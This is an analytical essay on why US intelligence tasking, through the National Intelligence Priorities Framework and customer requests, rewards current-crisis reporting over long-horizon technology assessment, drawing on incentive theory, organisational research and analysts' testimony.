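# Why intelligence tasking rewards current-crisis reporting over long-horizon technology assessment

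## How intelligence agencies are told what to work on

Intelligence agencies gather information about foreign governments, armed groups, economies and technologies, and interpret it for officials who decide on security and foreign policy. No agency has enough people, satellites or informants to study everything, so someone has to choose what it works on. Critics have complained for decades that US agencies spend too much effort on current crises and too little on slow developments, such as a new weapon or a new kind of computing, that could matter years from now. One common explanation is tasking, which means telling collectors (the people and systems that gather information) and analysts (the people who interpret it) what to work on, through formal priorities or direct requests. Most of the public evidence is American and may not hold for other countries.

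### Agencies, customers and products

The United States has 18 intelligence agencies and offices. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* lists half of them inside the Department of Defense. A Director of National Intelligence oversees all 18 and manages the national intelligence budget, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Director of National Intelligence (DNI)* (2024). The fiscal 2027 request for that budget was $81.9 billion, according to *Press Releases 2026* (2026) from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence.

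Officials who receive intelligence are called customers, and their requests shape what the agencies produce. Thomas Fingar is a former chairman of the National Intelligence Council, whose senior analysts write on behalf of all the agencies. In *Analysis in the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2011), he argues that the agencies exist separately because each serves a somewhat different set of customers, who trust "their" analysts more than anyone else's. He also points out that customers pay nothing for intelligence, so little stops them from asking for more.

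The best-known product is the President's Daily Brief, a short classified document that the agencies prepare for the president each working day. *Intelligence and Counterintelligence Types of intelligence reporting*, on the reference site American Foreign Relations, says the brief tends to get the most attention because it deals with immediate events. A National Intelligence Estimate takes longer to produce. It is a formal judgment on one question, which the National Intelligence Council produces with the agencies and which records their dissents. Congress requires the Annual Threat Assessment by law, and it has a public version. The 2026 edition, ODNI's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026), has a chapter on AI and quantum computing, but it covers threats "primarily during the next year". Its structure follows the president's National Security Strategy, as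 Director Tulsi Gabbard told senators in remarks that ODNI (2026) published.

Current intelligence is reporting on events of the last hours, days or weeks, usually for daily briefings. Strategic intelligence informs national strategy. It often looks far ahead, but an account of what a rival leader wants this month can also be strategic. People who argue about this subject often confuse "strategic" with "long-range". A long-horizon assessment is a study of how a subject may develop over years, so nobody can check its accuracy soon. Scientific and technical intelligence covers foreign research, weapons and technologies over any span of time. A report on yesterday's missile test is technical and current, while a study of where a country's missile programme could be in fifteen years is technical and long-horizon. Critics say this second kind of technical work is missing.

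### The priorities framework

In 1995 the Clinton administration formally sorted the intelligence agencies' priorities into tiers, with crises, including support to military operations, at the top. Hostile or destabilising countries came next, followed by cross-border threats such as drug trafficking and terrorism. Kringen (2015), in *Rethinking the Concept of Global Coverage in the US Intelligence Community*, recounts that people began asking almost at once who would watch everything outside the tiers. In October 1996 officials added "global coverage", a promise to maintain some coverage of the rest of the world.

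President George W. Bush replaced that system in February 2003 with the National Intelligence Priorities Framework, a matrix that ranks topics for different countries and groups. The National Security Agency, which intercepts communications, recommended the new process to its staff partly because it could adjust faster. The agency's internal notice, *NIPF* (2003), later released with the Snowden documents, described the process as "much more dynamic" than the old one.

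Intelligence Community Directive 204 sets the rules for the framework. Under the 2007 version, ODNI's *Roles and Responsibilities for the National Intelligence Priorities Framework*, a committee of cabinet-level officials reviewed a list of intelligence topics twice a year for the president to approve. ODNI staff then asked military, diplomatic, law-enforcement and other customers what they wanted, and worked out a rank for each country or non-state group under each topic. If missile development were a topic, for instance, Iran might rank high and Brazil at zero. The ranks filled the matrix, which the Director approved. Agencies had to use it to allocate their collectors and analysts, tie their collection requests and papers to the matching priorities, and report how well they had covered them. Officials updated the matrix twice a year and could change it in between when world events or policy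 shifted. The official in charge of the President's Daily Brief also had a formal duty to help develop the priorities.

Fingar, who ran the process for a time, said in a Stanford lecture, *Reducing Uncertainty* (2009), that the matrix covers roughly 280 countries and groups and 32 topics, or about 9,100 cells. When he took over, almost 2,300 of those cells carried a rank above zero. He told the audience that he could not defend 2,300 "priorities" with a straight face, and that his first instruction was to reduce the number. His staff made the most cuts in the two highest ranks, but the list stayed very long, so a place on it guarantees little.

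### Three versions of one directive

ODNI reissued the directive in January 2015 under a shorter title, the *National Intelligence Priorities Framework*, and rewrote it in January 2021 under the same title. The 2021 text is the latest version on the list of directives kept by the Federation of American Scientists, a research group. That version may not last, since ODNI's *Intelligence Community* page announces a review of all such policies for compliance with "Executive direction".

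| | 2007 | 2015 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing | "Sole mechanism" for setting priorities | "Primary mechanism" | System for setting priorities, managing risk and assessing performance |
| Clause on time | Matrix ensures "long-term intelligence issues are addressed" | Framework ensures "enduring and emerging" issues are addressed | "Enduring and emerging" issues get effective priority; resources go to the "most urgent and important" |
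| Review | Twice a year, plus ad hoc changes | Yearly publication, quarterly review, plus ad hoc changes | No fixed interval; only the Director may change a priority, ad hoc if need be |
| Hold on resources | Agencies "shall use" it in allocation | It "informs" allocation and budgets | Priorities and evaluations "inform" allocation and budgets |
| Who must raise long-term issues | National Intelligence Council | Nobody by name | Nobody by name; topic experts recommend ranks within their topics |
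| Check on agencies | Agencies report their coverage to the Director | Managers report yearly on what they adjusted | Director reports yearly to the president |

The 2007 wording called for attention to the long term, which rules out the simplest version of the complaint, that the rule itself neglected it. The later wording is weaker, though how much weaker is open to argument. It covers "enduring" issues, which last, and "emerging" issues, which have just appeared. Neither is quite the same as an issue that will matter in ten years, but a new technology could well qualify as "emerging". In the Federation of American Scientists' *A New Policy on Setting Intelligence Priorities*, the 2021 changes appear to be mostly minor rewording, apart from the new topic experts, a version of the matrix for close allies, and the removal of some limits on interception.

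The directive's public text did little to enforce the long-term clause. In 2007 it required the National Intelligence Council to identify long-term issues that deserved a rank, which could get an issue into the matrix. But it did not reserve a minimum share of effort for such an issue or set a penalty for an agency that gave it none. The coverage reports went to the Director, who could choose whether to act on a gap. By 2015 the directive no longer included the Council's duty to identify these issues, although the Council went on producing long-term assessments. The 2021 version added a yearly report to the president on how agencies had responded to the priorities. The directive describes this report twice, and the second description narrows it to priorities "established directly by the President". A technology topic near the bottom of the matrix could therefore go without coverage for years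 and never appear in such a report.

The matrix has one axis for topics and another for countries and groups, but none for time. If a foreign country's chip industry ranks fairly high, an agency can fill that cell with weekly notes on factory openings or with a ten-year study, and a tally of coverage would look the same either way. The ranks are secret, so outsiders cannot tell how high any technology stands.

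Low ranks can also discourage work that nobody has forbidden. Fingar describes analysts who hold back useful findings partly because an evaluator might ask, "Why are you spending time on low priority issues?" He was talking about analysts who spot diplomatic openings, but an analyst who wanted six months to study a low-ranked technology would presumably face the same question.

### How loosely the framework binds

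This account assumes that the framework governs what people do, but sources disagree about how much it does. The Federation of American Scientists considers it perhaps the most important administrative tool in US intelligence. In the RAND Corporation paper *Perspectives and Opportunities in Intelligence for U.S. Leaders*, Weinbaum, Parachini and colleagues (2018) take nearly the opposite view. They call the framework "only loosely associated" with day-to-day budget priorities and describe it as a rough set of guidelines that people cite when useful. They say routine tasking is decided by managers inside each branch of collection, whom the framework affects only marginally: the CIA for human sources, the National Security Agency for interception, and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency for imagery. Kringen is milder but also doubts the framework's influence, writing that the allocation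 of resources "only imperfectly models" its ranks.

None of these writers counted hours or dollars. The RAND paper relies on the experience of former officials and on existing studies, not new research. Still, the paper's view fits how budgets and authority are divided. The Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Community Programs, Management, and Enduring Issues* explains that military intelligence has its own budget process, separate from the national one. Under ODNI's 2021 text, the defense secretary keeps some control over collection tasking by agreement with the Director.

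If the RAND team is right, the long-term clause protects even less than its wording suggests, and direct requests from customers matter more. According to Fingar, officials want constant updates on everything in their area because they look foolish if they first hear of an event, even a trivial one, from a colleague or a member of Congress. Analysts need those officials' trust, so they err on the side of sending more current intelligence than necessary. Some officials say they would welcome more long-range work, but Fingar adds that their unspoken condition is that it not reduce their updates.

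This pressure does not reach every analyst. Fingar thinks that probably the majority can spend most of their time on planned work, such as filling gaps in knowledge or updating files on foreign science and technology. But planned work does not necessarily look far ahead, since an updated file describes the present.

A crisis could take collection time away from a technology topic. In a hypothetical example, a manager has 100 collection hours a week for five topics. A border dispute turns into a war, rises to the top rank and needs 20 more hours. The manager takes them from the lowest-ranked topic first, then from the next one up.

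| Topic | Hours before | Hours during the war | Hours after the ceasefire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival's armed forces | 35 | 35 | 35 |
| Terrorist groups | 25 | 25 | 35 |
| Border dispute | 15 | 35 | 15 |
| Drug trafficking | 15 | 5 | 15 |
| Foreign chip research | 10 | 0 | 0 |

After the ceasefire, 20 hours become available. Officials who work on drug trafficking noticed when they lost hours and ask for ten back, and those who work on terrorism ask for the other ten because they have a new concern. Nobody asks for hours on chip research because nobody was waiting for next week's report on it. The topic stays at zero hours until someone restores it, even though its rank in the matrix never changed and no one decided it was unimportant.

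The result depends on the manager's rule. If the manager had cut the other four topics in proportion, chip research would have kept about 7.6 of its ten hours. No public document sets out which rule managers follow. But Kringen reports that low-priority subjects get fewer collection resources and a narrower range of them, and that experienced analysts may not be available when such a subject suddenly matters. He was writing mostly about neglected countries, so applying this to technologies is a guess, though a reasonable one.

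### The claim and its rivals

The claim to be tested is that tasking, through both formal priorities and direct requests, rewards current intelligence so steadily that agencies produce less long-horizon technology assessment than the government's own interests call for. For the claim to hold, there must be a shortage, and tasking must be a cause of it. Two other explanations would account for much the same facts.

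One argument for spending little on long-range work is that it is unreliable. Fingar himself reports that when US analysts first tried to describe the world fifteen years ahead, in the mid-1990s, they had almost no intelligence to go on, and many just extended current trends. If that is the usual quality, the manager who removed the chip topic lost nothing of value. Fingar replies that strategic analysis should identify what is driving events, so that officials can change their course, rather than try to predict them. This is a fair description of the aim, but it makes the work hard to judge, because events can't prove a study wrong if it makes no predictions.

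Another explanation is that customers have good reasons not to want long-range work. Fingar found the market for it "small and episodic", and thought it hard for officials to plan past their own term "while piranhas are working on their legs". He argues that intelligence is a support function and that analysts who ignore their customers' needs become irrelevant. Yet in his 2009 lecture he agreed with the critics' main point, that reducing uncertainty about the future matters far more than telling officials what happened in the last few days. These positions are compatible because it may be reasonable for an official who will leave in two years to ignore a threat ten years away, even though it is unreasonable for the government to do so.

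Different evidence would favour each explanation. If agencies do little long-range work because it is unreliable, they should have kept it up on subjects where it proved accurate. If the reason is that customers have no use for it, they should leave good studies unread even when the studies are free and on time. The strongest evidence for tasking would be a case where the instructions changed, the analysts and the subject stayed the same, and the analysts produced different work.

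## Theories of why short-term work wins

The hypothetical office above stopped spending time on chip research because nobody was waiting for a report on it. Economists and organisation theorists have described several ways this can happen, mostly with companies in mind. Some blame what the organisation rewards, while others blame deadlines, habit, or the meetings and reports that carry information. The differences matter because a remedy that works under one theory can fail under another.

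### Countable and uncountable work

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies workers who have several duties, only some of which the employer can measure. In its opening example, a school ties teachers' pay to pupils' test scores. The teachers may work harder, but critics fear that they will drill the basic skills in the test and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing. The paper's model shows when the critics are right.

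In the model, the worker receives a fixed salary plus a reward that rises in a straight line with measured performance:

w = αᵀx + β

The reward rates that serve the employer best are:

α = (I + r[Cᵢⱼ]Σ)⁻¹B′

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| w | The worker's total pay |
| x | Measured performance on each task, which equals effort plus random error |
| α | Reward per unit of measured performance on each task; αᵀx multiplies each measure by its rate and adds up the results |
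| β | Fixed salary |
| B′ | Benefit to the employer of a little more effort on each task (B₁ for task 1, B₂ for task 2) |
| Cᵢⱼ | How much effort on task j raises the worker's personal cost of a little more effort on task i; [Cᵢⱼ] is the table of all these numbers |
| Σ | Size of the measurement errors and how they move together; σ₁² is the variance of the error for task 1 |
| r | How strongly the worker dislikes risk |
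| I | The identity matrix, which plays the part of the number 1 |

The employer cannot see effort and can influence it only through the reward. The worker adds effort to each task until the reward for a little more equals the personal cost of that extra effort. Knowing this, the employer chooses the reward rates that maximise the benefit of the work, minus the worker's cost of effort, minus ½rαᵀΣα, the cost of making the worker's income depend on luck. The salary β drops out because it only transfers money between the two. Solving this problem gives the formula, as long as the worker puts some effort into every task.

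Suppose an analyst has two tasks: daily items, which a manager can count, and a technology study, whose quality nobody can measure for years. The manager has nothing on which to base a reward for the study, so its rate is zero. The best rate for daily items is then:

α₁ = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / [1 + rσ₁²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)]

C₁₂/C₂₂ is how much effort the analyst takes from the study for each extra unit of effort on daily items. The numerator is therefore the value of more daily work minus the value of the study work it displaces. The denominator reduces the reward further if the analyst dislikes risk and the count is noisy.

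Suppose an extra unit of daily work is worth 4, an extra unit of study work is worth 6, and each extra unit of daily work displaces half a unit of study. If daily work is counted perfectly, the best reward for it is 4 − 3 = 1, a quarter of what it would be if the study did not exist. If the study work were worth 10, the best reward would be −1, and the agency would do better to discourage daily items even though each one is useful.

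The effect is strongest when the analyst doesn't care which task an hour goes to. With any reward for daily items, the analyst then does no work on the study, because hours spent on the study earn nothing. Holmstrom and Milgrom proved that if the job is worthless without the unmeasured task, the employer should pay a flat salary with no bonus, even to a worker who does not mind risk.

The model is harder to apply to intelligence analysts because they already earn salaries. In this model, a worker on a flat salary is willing to do a certain amount of work and will divide it however the employer asks, so pay alone cannot explain a shortage of long-range studies. Something else, such as promotion or the prestige of appearing in the President's Daily Brief, has to reward daily items. The evidence on this comes from analysts' own accounts. The employer also has to want the studies. If the government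 gains little from them, B₂ is small, and an analyst who neglects them is doing the job correctly.

The two kinds of work might also help each other. An analyst who writes weekly notes on chip factories may find a ten-year study of the industry easier to write. C₁₂ is then negative, and a reward for the notes also produces more work on the study. This seems plausible if the analyst follows one industry, but less so if managers move the analyst from crisis to crisis.

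Holmstrom and Milgrom's remedy is to split the work. They found that even if two workers are identical, one should take the hard-to-measure tasks, with weaker incentives and a lighter load, and the other should take the easy-to-measure ones. They warn that employers have less freedom to sort tasks this way than their model assumes. The model also fits pay over a month, a quarter or perhaps a year better than longer periods, and it can take years to see whether a technology study was useful. Even so, *Why organizations fail* (Garicano and Rayo, 2015) treats short-termism in general as a case of the multitask problem.

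### An analyst's arithmetic

A made-up example shows how large the gap can get. An analyst can write daily items or a technology study, and either earns credits, which stand for whatever helps a career. For simplicity, the credit for a daily item equals its value to the state.

| | Daily item | Technology study |
|---|---|---|
| Hours of work | 5 | 400 |
| Credits if it succeeds | 1 | 100 |
| Chance that the analyst gets the credit | 50% | 10% |
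| Analyst's expected credits per hour | 0.1 | 0.025 |
| Value to the state per hour | 0.1 | 0.25 |

An hour on the study is worth two and a half times as much to the state as an hour on daily items, but it earns the analyst only a quarter as much. The analyst gets less because, although the study is worth 100 credits to the state, there is only a 10% chance that events will vindicate it before the analyst moves to another post.

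Risk adds to the advantage of short-term work. In 400 hours, the analyst could write 80 daily items and expect 40 credits, with a standard deviation of about 4.5 if the items succeed or fail independently. The study would earn either 100 credits or none, with an expected value of 10 and a standard deviation of 30.

An agency could equalise the hourly credit for long studies and daily items by replacing the credit for vindication with 40 credits for a completed study, since 40 credits over 400 hours is 0.1 per hour. If the analyst also kept the chance of the vindication credit, 30 would be enough. But completion is easier to count than quality, so the multitask problem would recur within the study, with analysts rewarded for finishing it rather than doing it well. An analyst who spends 100 hours padding old material to the expected length earns 0.4 credits per hour, four times the rate for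 daily items. Reviewers could reject the worst padding, but they would have to judge the reasoning because they could not yet judge the forecast.

Other fixes avoid padding but have drawbacks. Cutting the credit for a daily item from 1 to 0.25 would also equalise the two, at 0.025 per hour, but analysts might then put less effort into daily items that officials need. Postings long enough to raise the chance of vindication to 40% would also work, but the agency would have to be willing to keep people at one desk for many years.

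This argument assumes that a study is worth 100 credits on average, counting both good and bad studies. If a correct study is worth 100 credits, a wrong one is worth nothing, and only three in ten are correct, the average is 30 credits, or 0.075 per hour. Daily items are then the better use of the state's time as well as the analyst's.

### Deadlines, habit and attention

Short-term work can win even if nobody gets a special reward for it. The idea that routine drives out planning comes from March and Simon's *Organizations* (1993), first published in 1958, and is named after Gresham's law, the old claim that bad money drives good money out of circulation. Simon returned to the idea in a later essay, which Farnam Street's *The Inevitable Failure of Organizational Planning* reproduces at length. He argued that everyday work and crises have deadlines and planning often doesn't, so managers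 spend their time on whatever is due.

American military aviation offers an example. From 1919 to 1926, technical staff at McCook Field in Ohio did a great deal of fundamental research while other officials handled procurement in Washington. In 1927 a reorganisation put procurement and development in one new division to coordinate them better. Testing and administrative work for procurement then crowded out long-term research on engines, which the reorganisers had not intended. Acquisition Talk's *Gresham's Law of Programming* (2022) reprints this account from Mark Mandeles. It is a single case with no comparison group, and it fits the multitask model about equally well, since procurement tests are easy to count.

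Simon was less hopeful than Holmstrom and Milgrom about splitting the work. He thought a separate planning unit was the obvious remedy, but gave two reasons it might fail. If the planners are good, senior managers keep asking them for advice, and they get caught up in short deadlines again. If the unit isolates itself to avoid this, the rest of the organisation finds its plans hard to understand or accept. Simon recommended a balance, with some rotation of staff between planning and operations. Holmstrom and Milgrom's result concerns only who does the work, but Simon also asked who would use it. For intelligence, finding someone to use a long-range study may well be harder than finding someone to produce it.

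March (1991), in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*, distinguished exploitation, refining what an organisation already does, from exploration, searching for new possibilities. The results of exploration are less certain, arrive later and often appear in a different part of the organisation. People therefore learn faster from exploitation and get better at it, which gives them more reason to keep doing it. An intelligence office that writes daily items for ten years becomes very good at them, and its first long-range study will probably be poor. That study then looks like proof that long-range work is unreliable, though the real cause may be lack of practice.

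March also simulated how organisations learn, using 50 people with beliefs about 30 facts and a set of official beliefs. In each round, people adopted some of the official beliefs, and the official beliefs shifted towards those of the people who knew more. The organisation ended up knowing most when people were slow to conform and it was quick to learn from them, because it can't learn anything new from people who have already adopted its beliefs. An agency that rapidly trains recruits to cover the usual subjects in the usual way could lose knowledge like this, although a simulation can't show that any agency has.

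March warned that organisations which only explore have "too many undeveloped new ideas and too little distinctive competence", so his argument does not establish how much long-range work an agency needs. Exploration also only loosely matches long-horizon assessment, because a yearly update of a missile forecast looks far ahead but is routine, and a short item about an unfamiliar laboratory could be exploration.

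Ocasio (1997), in *Towards an Attention-Based View of the Firm*, argued that what a company does depends on what its decision-makers notice, which depends heavily on their situation. He cited experiments by Robert Cialdini and colleagues, who found that how much people littered depended on how much litter was already on the ground and what others did. In a company, the situation consists largely of meetings, reports and budget requests, each with its own agenda and deadline. The President's Daily Brief works much like one of these reports. There is no obvious day to include a development that takes eight years, so an official could believe that foreign chip research matters and still never spend a morning on it.

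Ocasio offered the attention-based view of the firm as an alternative to economists' incentive-based explanations, though he did not consider it a full theory of how firms behave. Its one useful prediction is that a regular meeting on long-range technology should shift officials' attention even if pay, promotion and staff stay the same. Apart from that prediction, the theory is hard to refute, because almost any pattern of attention can be explained by some feature of the meetings or reports.

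Most of this research concerns companies. A 2011 volume from the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, points out that intelligence agencies lack the market pressure that pushes companies to adapt. An agency can keep its budget even if it explores so little that a company doing the same may lose its customers to a rival. If anything, the pull towards short-term work should be stronger in government, but this is an inference from theory.

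### The asymmetry of warning

A successful warning can also look like a mistake. If analysts warn of a surprise and officials prevent it, outsiders see a warning and no event, just as they would after a false alarm. According to a review on E-International Relations, the political scientist Richard Betts contrasted success, which means preventing a disaster, with failure, which is acute and measurable.

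Suppose analysts give ten warnings about foreign weapons programmes. Three are correct, and officials prevent all three threats. None of the ten threats then materialises, so the analysts' apparent success rate is zero.

This alone does not favour short-term work, since a warning about an attack next week has the same problem. Missed threats are also highly visible, which gives analysts a reason to warn more often. Garicano and Posner (2005), in *Intelligence Failures*, applied organisational economics to a missed threat, the September 11 attacks, and a false alarm, the belief that Saddam Hussein still had weapons of mass destruction. Each error led to a high-level commission, and neither involved a technology that was still years away.

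The incentives change when a forecast looks fifteen years ahead. Neither a miss nor a false alarm comes to light soon, so the analyst has little to fear from either. But writing a warning takes hundreds of hours now and means asking officials for money or attention. Staying silent has no consequences until the surprise arrives, and by then someone else has the job. Elected officials may face a similar problem with voters, which statistical studies can test.

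Fear of leaving a written record could also discourage long-term forecasts. Garicano and Rayo describe how people may hold back information that would leave a paper trail, according to a summary by SIOE, a society for organisational economists. Intelligence insiders have blamed this habit for failures before the Iraq war. A fifteen-year forecast stays on record for a long time, although its author may have retired before anyone checks it.

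### The case for current reporting

An agency with no distorted incentives might still spend most of its time on current events. A warning of an attack is worthless once the attack has happened, while a study of foreign chip research loses little if it is a month late. Officials can often act on a current report, but may have no decision to make about a technology that is ten years away. Within days or weeks, analysts can check a near-term indicator, such as troops moving towards a border, and learn from the result.

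Bick and Potter (2026) make part of this case in *Recalibrating U.S. Intelligence Strategy for an Uncertain Global Order*, writing that when resources are finite, "privileging observable capabilities and near-term indicators has been a rational response". They were explaining why analysts discounted foreign leaders' speeches, which are often bluff, but the same reasoning could apply to technology studies. They also think that analysts' frameworks often favour long-run trends as well as near-term warnings, and leave less room for autocrats' political timetables. That attention to long-run trends doesn't fit the simple view that agencies ignore the long run.

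Yet Bick and Potter believe this approach now does more harm than it used to. They report that in the 2010s analysts widely dismissed Chinese leaders' calls for self-reliance in semiconductors and AI, and that China later made its own 7-nanometre chips. They also point out that US intelligence correctly predicted Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, but that officials expected Kyiv to fall quickly and were underprepared for the industrial demands of a long war.

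News goes stale, which justifies doing urgent work first but is a weak reason to postpone a study indefinitely. Suppose the study worth 100 credits loses half a credit for each week of delay, and a 40-hour week of daily items is worth 4 credits. Whenever the agency does the study, it gives up ten weeks of daily items, worth 40 credits. A manager may put the study off, thinking that half a credit is a small loss for saving 4, but the delay saves nothing because next week's daily items will also be worth 4 credits. Delay makes sense only if a quieter period is coming. If it never comes, the study's value falls to 40 credits after 120 weeks, and from then on the agency should drop it.

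The point about usefulness also has limits, because some responses, such as building a domestic industry, take so long that a warning is useful only if it comes years ahead. The best argument for current reporting is probably that long-range work is hard to check. If nobody can tell a good study from a bad one, an agency that orders more studies may just get more bad ones.

### Telling the explanations apart

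An agency that spends nine-tenths of its hours on current events could be acting sensibly or responding to bad incentives, and the split of hours does not show which. Seeing what happens when conditions change would help more.

| Change | If rewards cause a shortage | If current reporting is worth more |
|---|---|---|
| Crises ease for several months | Analysts fill the time with minor daily items | Hours move to longer studies |
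| Managers drop the least-read daily items | Few customers notice, and little harm follows | Customers make worse decisions |
| The agency gives credit for completed studies | Analysts write more studies, including some useful ones and some padded ones | Analysts write more studies, but the government gains little |
| Analysts stay longer in each post | They do more long-range work | Little changes |
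| One kind of long-range study proves accurate and useful | Analysts still avoid it | The agency does more of it |

A quiet period is probably the most practical test of these theories, because it requires no reform. As crises ease, the least important daily item becomes less valuable, so an agency that had been choosing sensibly should shift toward long-term work. If it doesn't, the cause could still be habit, since analysts who have written daily items for ten years may keep writing them whatever the rewards.

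A new promotion rule that rewards long studies could help show whether analysts favor short-term work because of rewards or habit. If rewards are the main cause, analysts should start more long studies soon after the rule changes. If they first have to learn how to write good ones, useful results will take longer. Simon's explanation suggests another trial that gives a study a firm deadline and a named reader without changing the credit analysts get for it.

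Longer postings are harder to interpret because people who choose to stay at one desk for ten years may already have preferred long-range work. Complaints about missing daily items are also weak evidence. They show that customers want the items, but customers do not see the study an analyst could have written in the same hours.

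## What analysts and their customers say

Analysts know which studies they have given up, and hundreds of them have talked to researchers about their work. Rob Johnston, an anthropologist who began a two-year fellowship at the CIA in September 2001, collected most of this testimony and published his results in *Analytic Culture in the US Intelligence Community* (Center for the Study of Intelligence, 2005). His assignment was to identify what harms intelligence analysis, so he was looking for problems from the start.

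Johnston interviewed 489 people. Of these, 345 worked or had worked in intelligence, 73 were academics, 53 researched intelligence technology, and only 18 were customers. He also watched 325 analysts at work or in training, ran focus groups and took part in analysis himself. He found many interviewees through recommendations, which can fill a sample with like-minded people, so he also approached some strangers and followed up their recommendations separately.

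### Time for longer work

Most of the analysts Johnston interviewed said time was one of their greatest constraints, and he observed the same. They described a general shift towards customers' immediate needs, while the amount of raw intelligence they had to read kept growing. One spent the working day reading, answering email, coordinating papers and writing, and did most of the real analysis at home. Johnston gives only a few figures, and they vary widely.

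| Analyst | Share of time for longer or self-chosen work |
|---|---|
| Compared the present with about 15 years earlier | 60% then, 20–25% now |
| Gave only a current figure | About 30% |
| Could write longer pieces but saw little reason to | About 20% |
| Worked at a "slow desk" | Perhaps 60% or more |

In a 40-hour week, the first analyst's time for long-term work would have fallen from 24 hours to between 8 and 10. But this is one person's memory of 15 years, and Johnston doesn't say whether the analyst had changed jobs or taken on more duties. The analyst at the slow desk still had about as much time for long-term work as the first analyst remembered once having, so the subject an analyst covers may affect that time as much as the decade does.

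A minority felt no time pressure. One of them worked in an office that did only current reporting, and another preferred a busy desk to a quiet one. Their satisfaction is not evidence that anyone in those offices was doing long-range work.

None of these analysts explained what they meant by "long-term", and a long paper doesn't necessarily look far into the future. Their complaints are therefore fairly direct evidence that agencies did less in-depth work, but only indirect evidence that they did less long-horizon assessment.

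Some offices once had separate groups for current reporting and longer studies, which is close to what Holmstrom and Milgrom's multitask model recommends. One analyst said little of this arrangement was left and could not explain what had happened to it.

Time pressure also affected how analysts reasoned. Many told Johnston that they began a paper by reading what their agency had already published on the subject. He argues that this saves time but leads them to look for evidence that supports the existing view. An analyst who changed a published judgment could also lose trust and influence. One had disagreed with the office's position as a newcomer and had been "more careful" since. Deferring to earlier judgments could especially harm a study of the next ten years, which is most useful when it identifies a break with the past. Time pressure may therefore make some long-range work poor as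 well as scarce, which weakens the argument that agencies neglect it only because it is unreliable.

Several years later, the sociologist Bridget Nolan gathered separate evidence in a study of the National Counterterrorism Center, which brings together staff from several agencies. She was a CIA counterterrorism analyst from 2007 to 2011. In late 2010 she interviewed 20 people, most of whom she already knew (Nolan, 2018, *Ethnographic Research in the U.S. Intelligence Community*). Many colleagues told her they were often unsure what their jobs were. According to the Federation of American Scientists' summary of her 2013 dissertation, analysts described a flood of complicated information and poor access to the information they needed.

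Counterterrorism is urgent by nature, so overload there is weak evidence about a desk that follows foreign laboratories. The time analysts take to become useful is more relevant. Nolan's colleagues told her not to expect to publish anything for at least a few months, and maybe a year. An analyst who moves to a new subject every two years could spend much of that time learning the job, with little left for a long study.

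### Promotion and prestige

The multitask model requires a reward for daily items. Johnston's interviewees said this reward was promotion, which they thought depended on how many daily items they produced and on recognition from senior policymakers. One compared a 12-page study with a single paragraph in a daily brief and said whoever wrote the paragraph would get the recognition. Another admitted that promoting people for quantity was not official policy, but said managers did it because they could not measure anything else. One group gave its $5,000 "team award" to the person who had published the most.

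One analyst in the study could have spent about a fifth of each week on longer pieces but asked, "why should I?" This analyst believed that people who did not write for the daily briefs would not move into management. Others said they were too busy with today's problems to think about next month's, which fits Simon's idea that deadlines crowd out planning. That idea does not explain the first analyst, who had the time. Career incentives and deadlines probably both played a part, perhaps in different offices.

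Johnston reported employees' views of the promotion system but did not check them against personnel records. Employees who miss a promotion have a reason to blame the criteria. An agency could test these views by comparing promotion rates among analysts with similar experience who wrote different mixes of daily items and long studies. Even a mistaken belief about promotion would influence which work analysts choose.

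Johnston thought whole agencies faced a similar incentive. Current reporting gives them regular contact with the policymakers who fund them. The in-depth research behind good warnings takes longer to produce results, and policymakers often take a successful warning for granted. He wanted agencies to find out which use of analysts was better, and whether reporting and warning should be separate careers, before deciding whether to move resources out of current reporting.

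### What customers want

The managers in Johnston's study disagreed about what their customers wanted. One said customers never complained about the daily products and probably had no time for longer ones. Another said customers liked bigger pieces because they wanted context. A third had never met a customer who asked for more to read, and a fourth thought customers only wanted to avoid surprises and didn't care which products helped them do it.

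They may all have been right, since they served different people. But a manager who assumes that customers want only daily items will offer little else and so have no chance to learn otherwise. In the findings on time and production, Johnston quotes analysts and managers but no customers, so those findings cannot settle who was right.

Kenneth Lieberthal is a China specialist who had received intelligence as a White House official. His *The U.S. Intelligence Community and Foreign Policy* (2009) draws on anonymous interviews with current and former officials who wrote or used intelligence. Former senior policymakers told him that National Intelligence Estimates were often too late, too long and too detailed. Many ran to 90 pages or more. Officials skimmed the main judgments, put the document in a safe to read later, and never found the time. Some thought the estimates' only benefit was that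 writing them forced the agencies to compare their views.

These estimates are poor evidence of whether customers would ignore good long-range work, because customers considered them late and Lieberthal thought many were bland compromises between agencies. He also found that estimates of an adversary's particular weapons and capabilities could be very useful to military planners. Planners have to make decisions about weapons that a rival might field years later, but a diplomat preparing for next week's summit does not. Demand for long-range technology work may depend mostly on whether customers have such decisions to make.

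Johnston has since become more pessimistic about demand. In a 2025 Statecraft interview, *How to Be a Good Intelligence Analyst*, he said that policymakers can do nothing with a warning that a crisis will probably come in ten years, because they have to worry about the next election. He said a day's notice was too short for them to act, and he thought two or three weeks was best. But he said many customers did not know to ask for that, and asked questions as broad as "Whither China?"

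His example was the fall of Egypt's president, Hosni Mubarak, in 2011. Johnston said the agencies had warned for ten years that Mubarak would fall but could not predict the day, and officials then complained that nobody had told them. Johnston was defending his former colleagues, and it is not hard to predict that an ageing ruler will eventually lose power. But if his account is right, analysts had made the long-range judgment and officials had little use for it. The ideal of two or three weeks also suits a political crisis better than a technology, because responding to a technology can take years.

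Johnston also told Statecraft that the agencies combine the president's own list of concerns with the National Intelligence Priorities Framework and assign collectors and analysts accordingly. His account makes the framework sound more binding than the RAND team did. Tunisia ranked low, and the CIA had at one time given it half of one full-time post. When protests there set off the Arab Spring, perhaps a dozen analysts across all the agencies were following the country. Managers then had to move people in from other work.

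He did not think this was foolish. He compared constant preparation for rare shocks to betting every day that the stock market will crash, which loses money until the day it pays. Agencies would need far more people to work that way, and he said extra money usually goes to collection systems instead. When officials asked for money to free two hours of each analyst's day for thinking, they got "blank stares", and members of Congress wanted to know what the money would produce.

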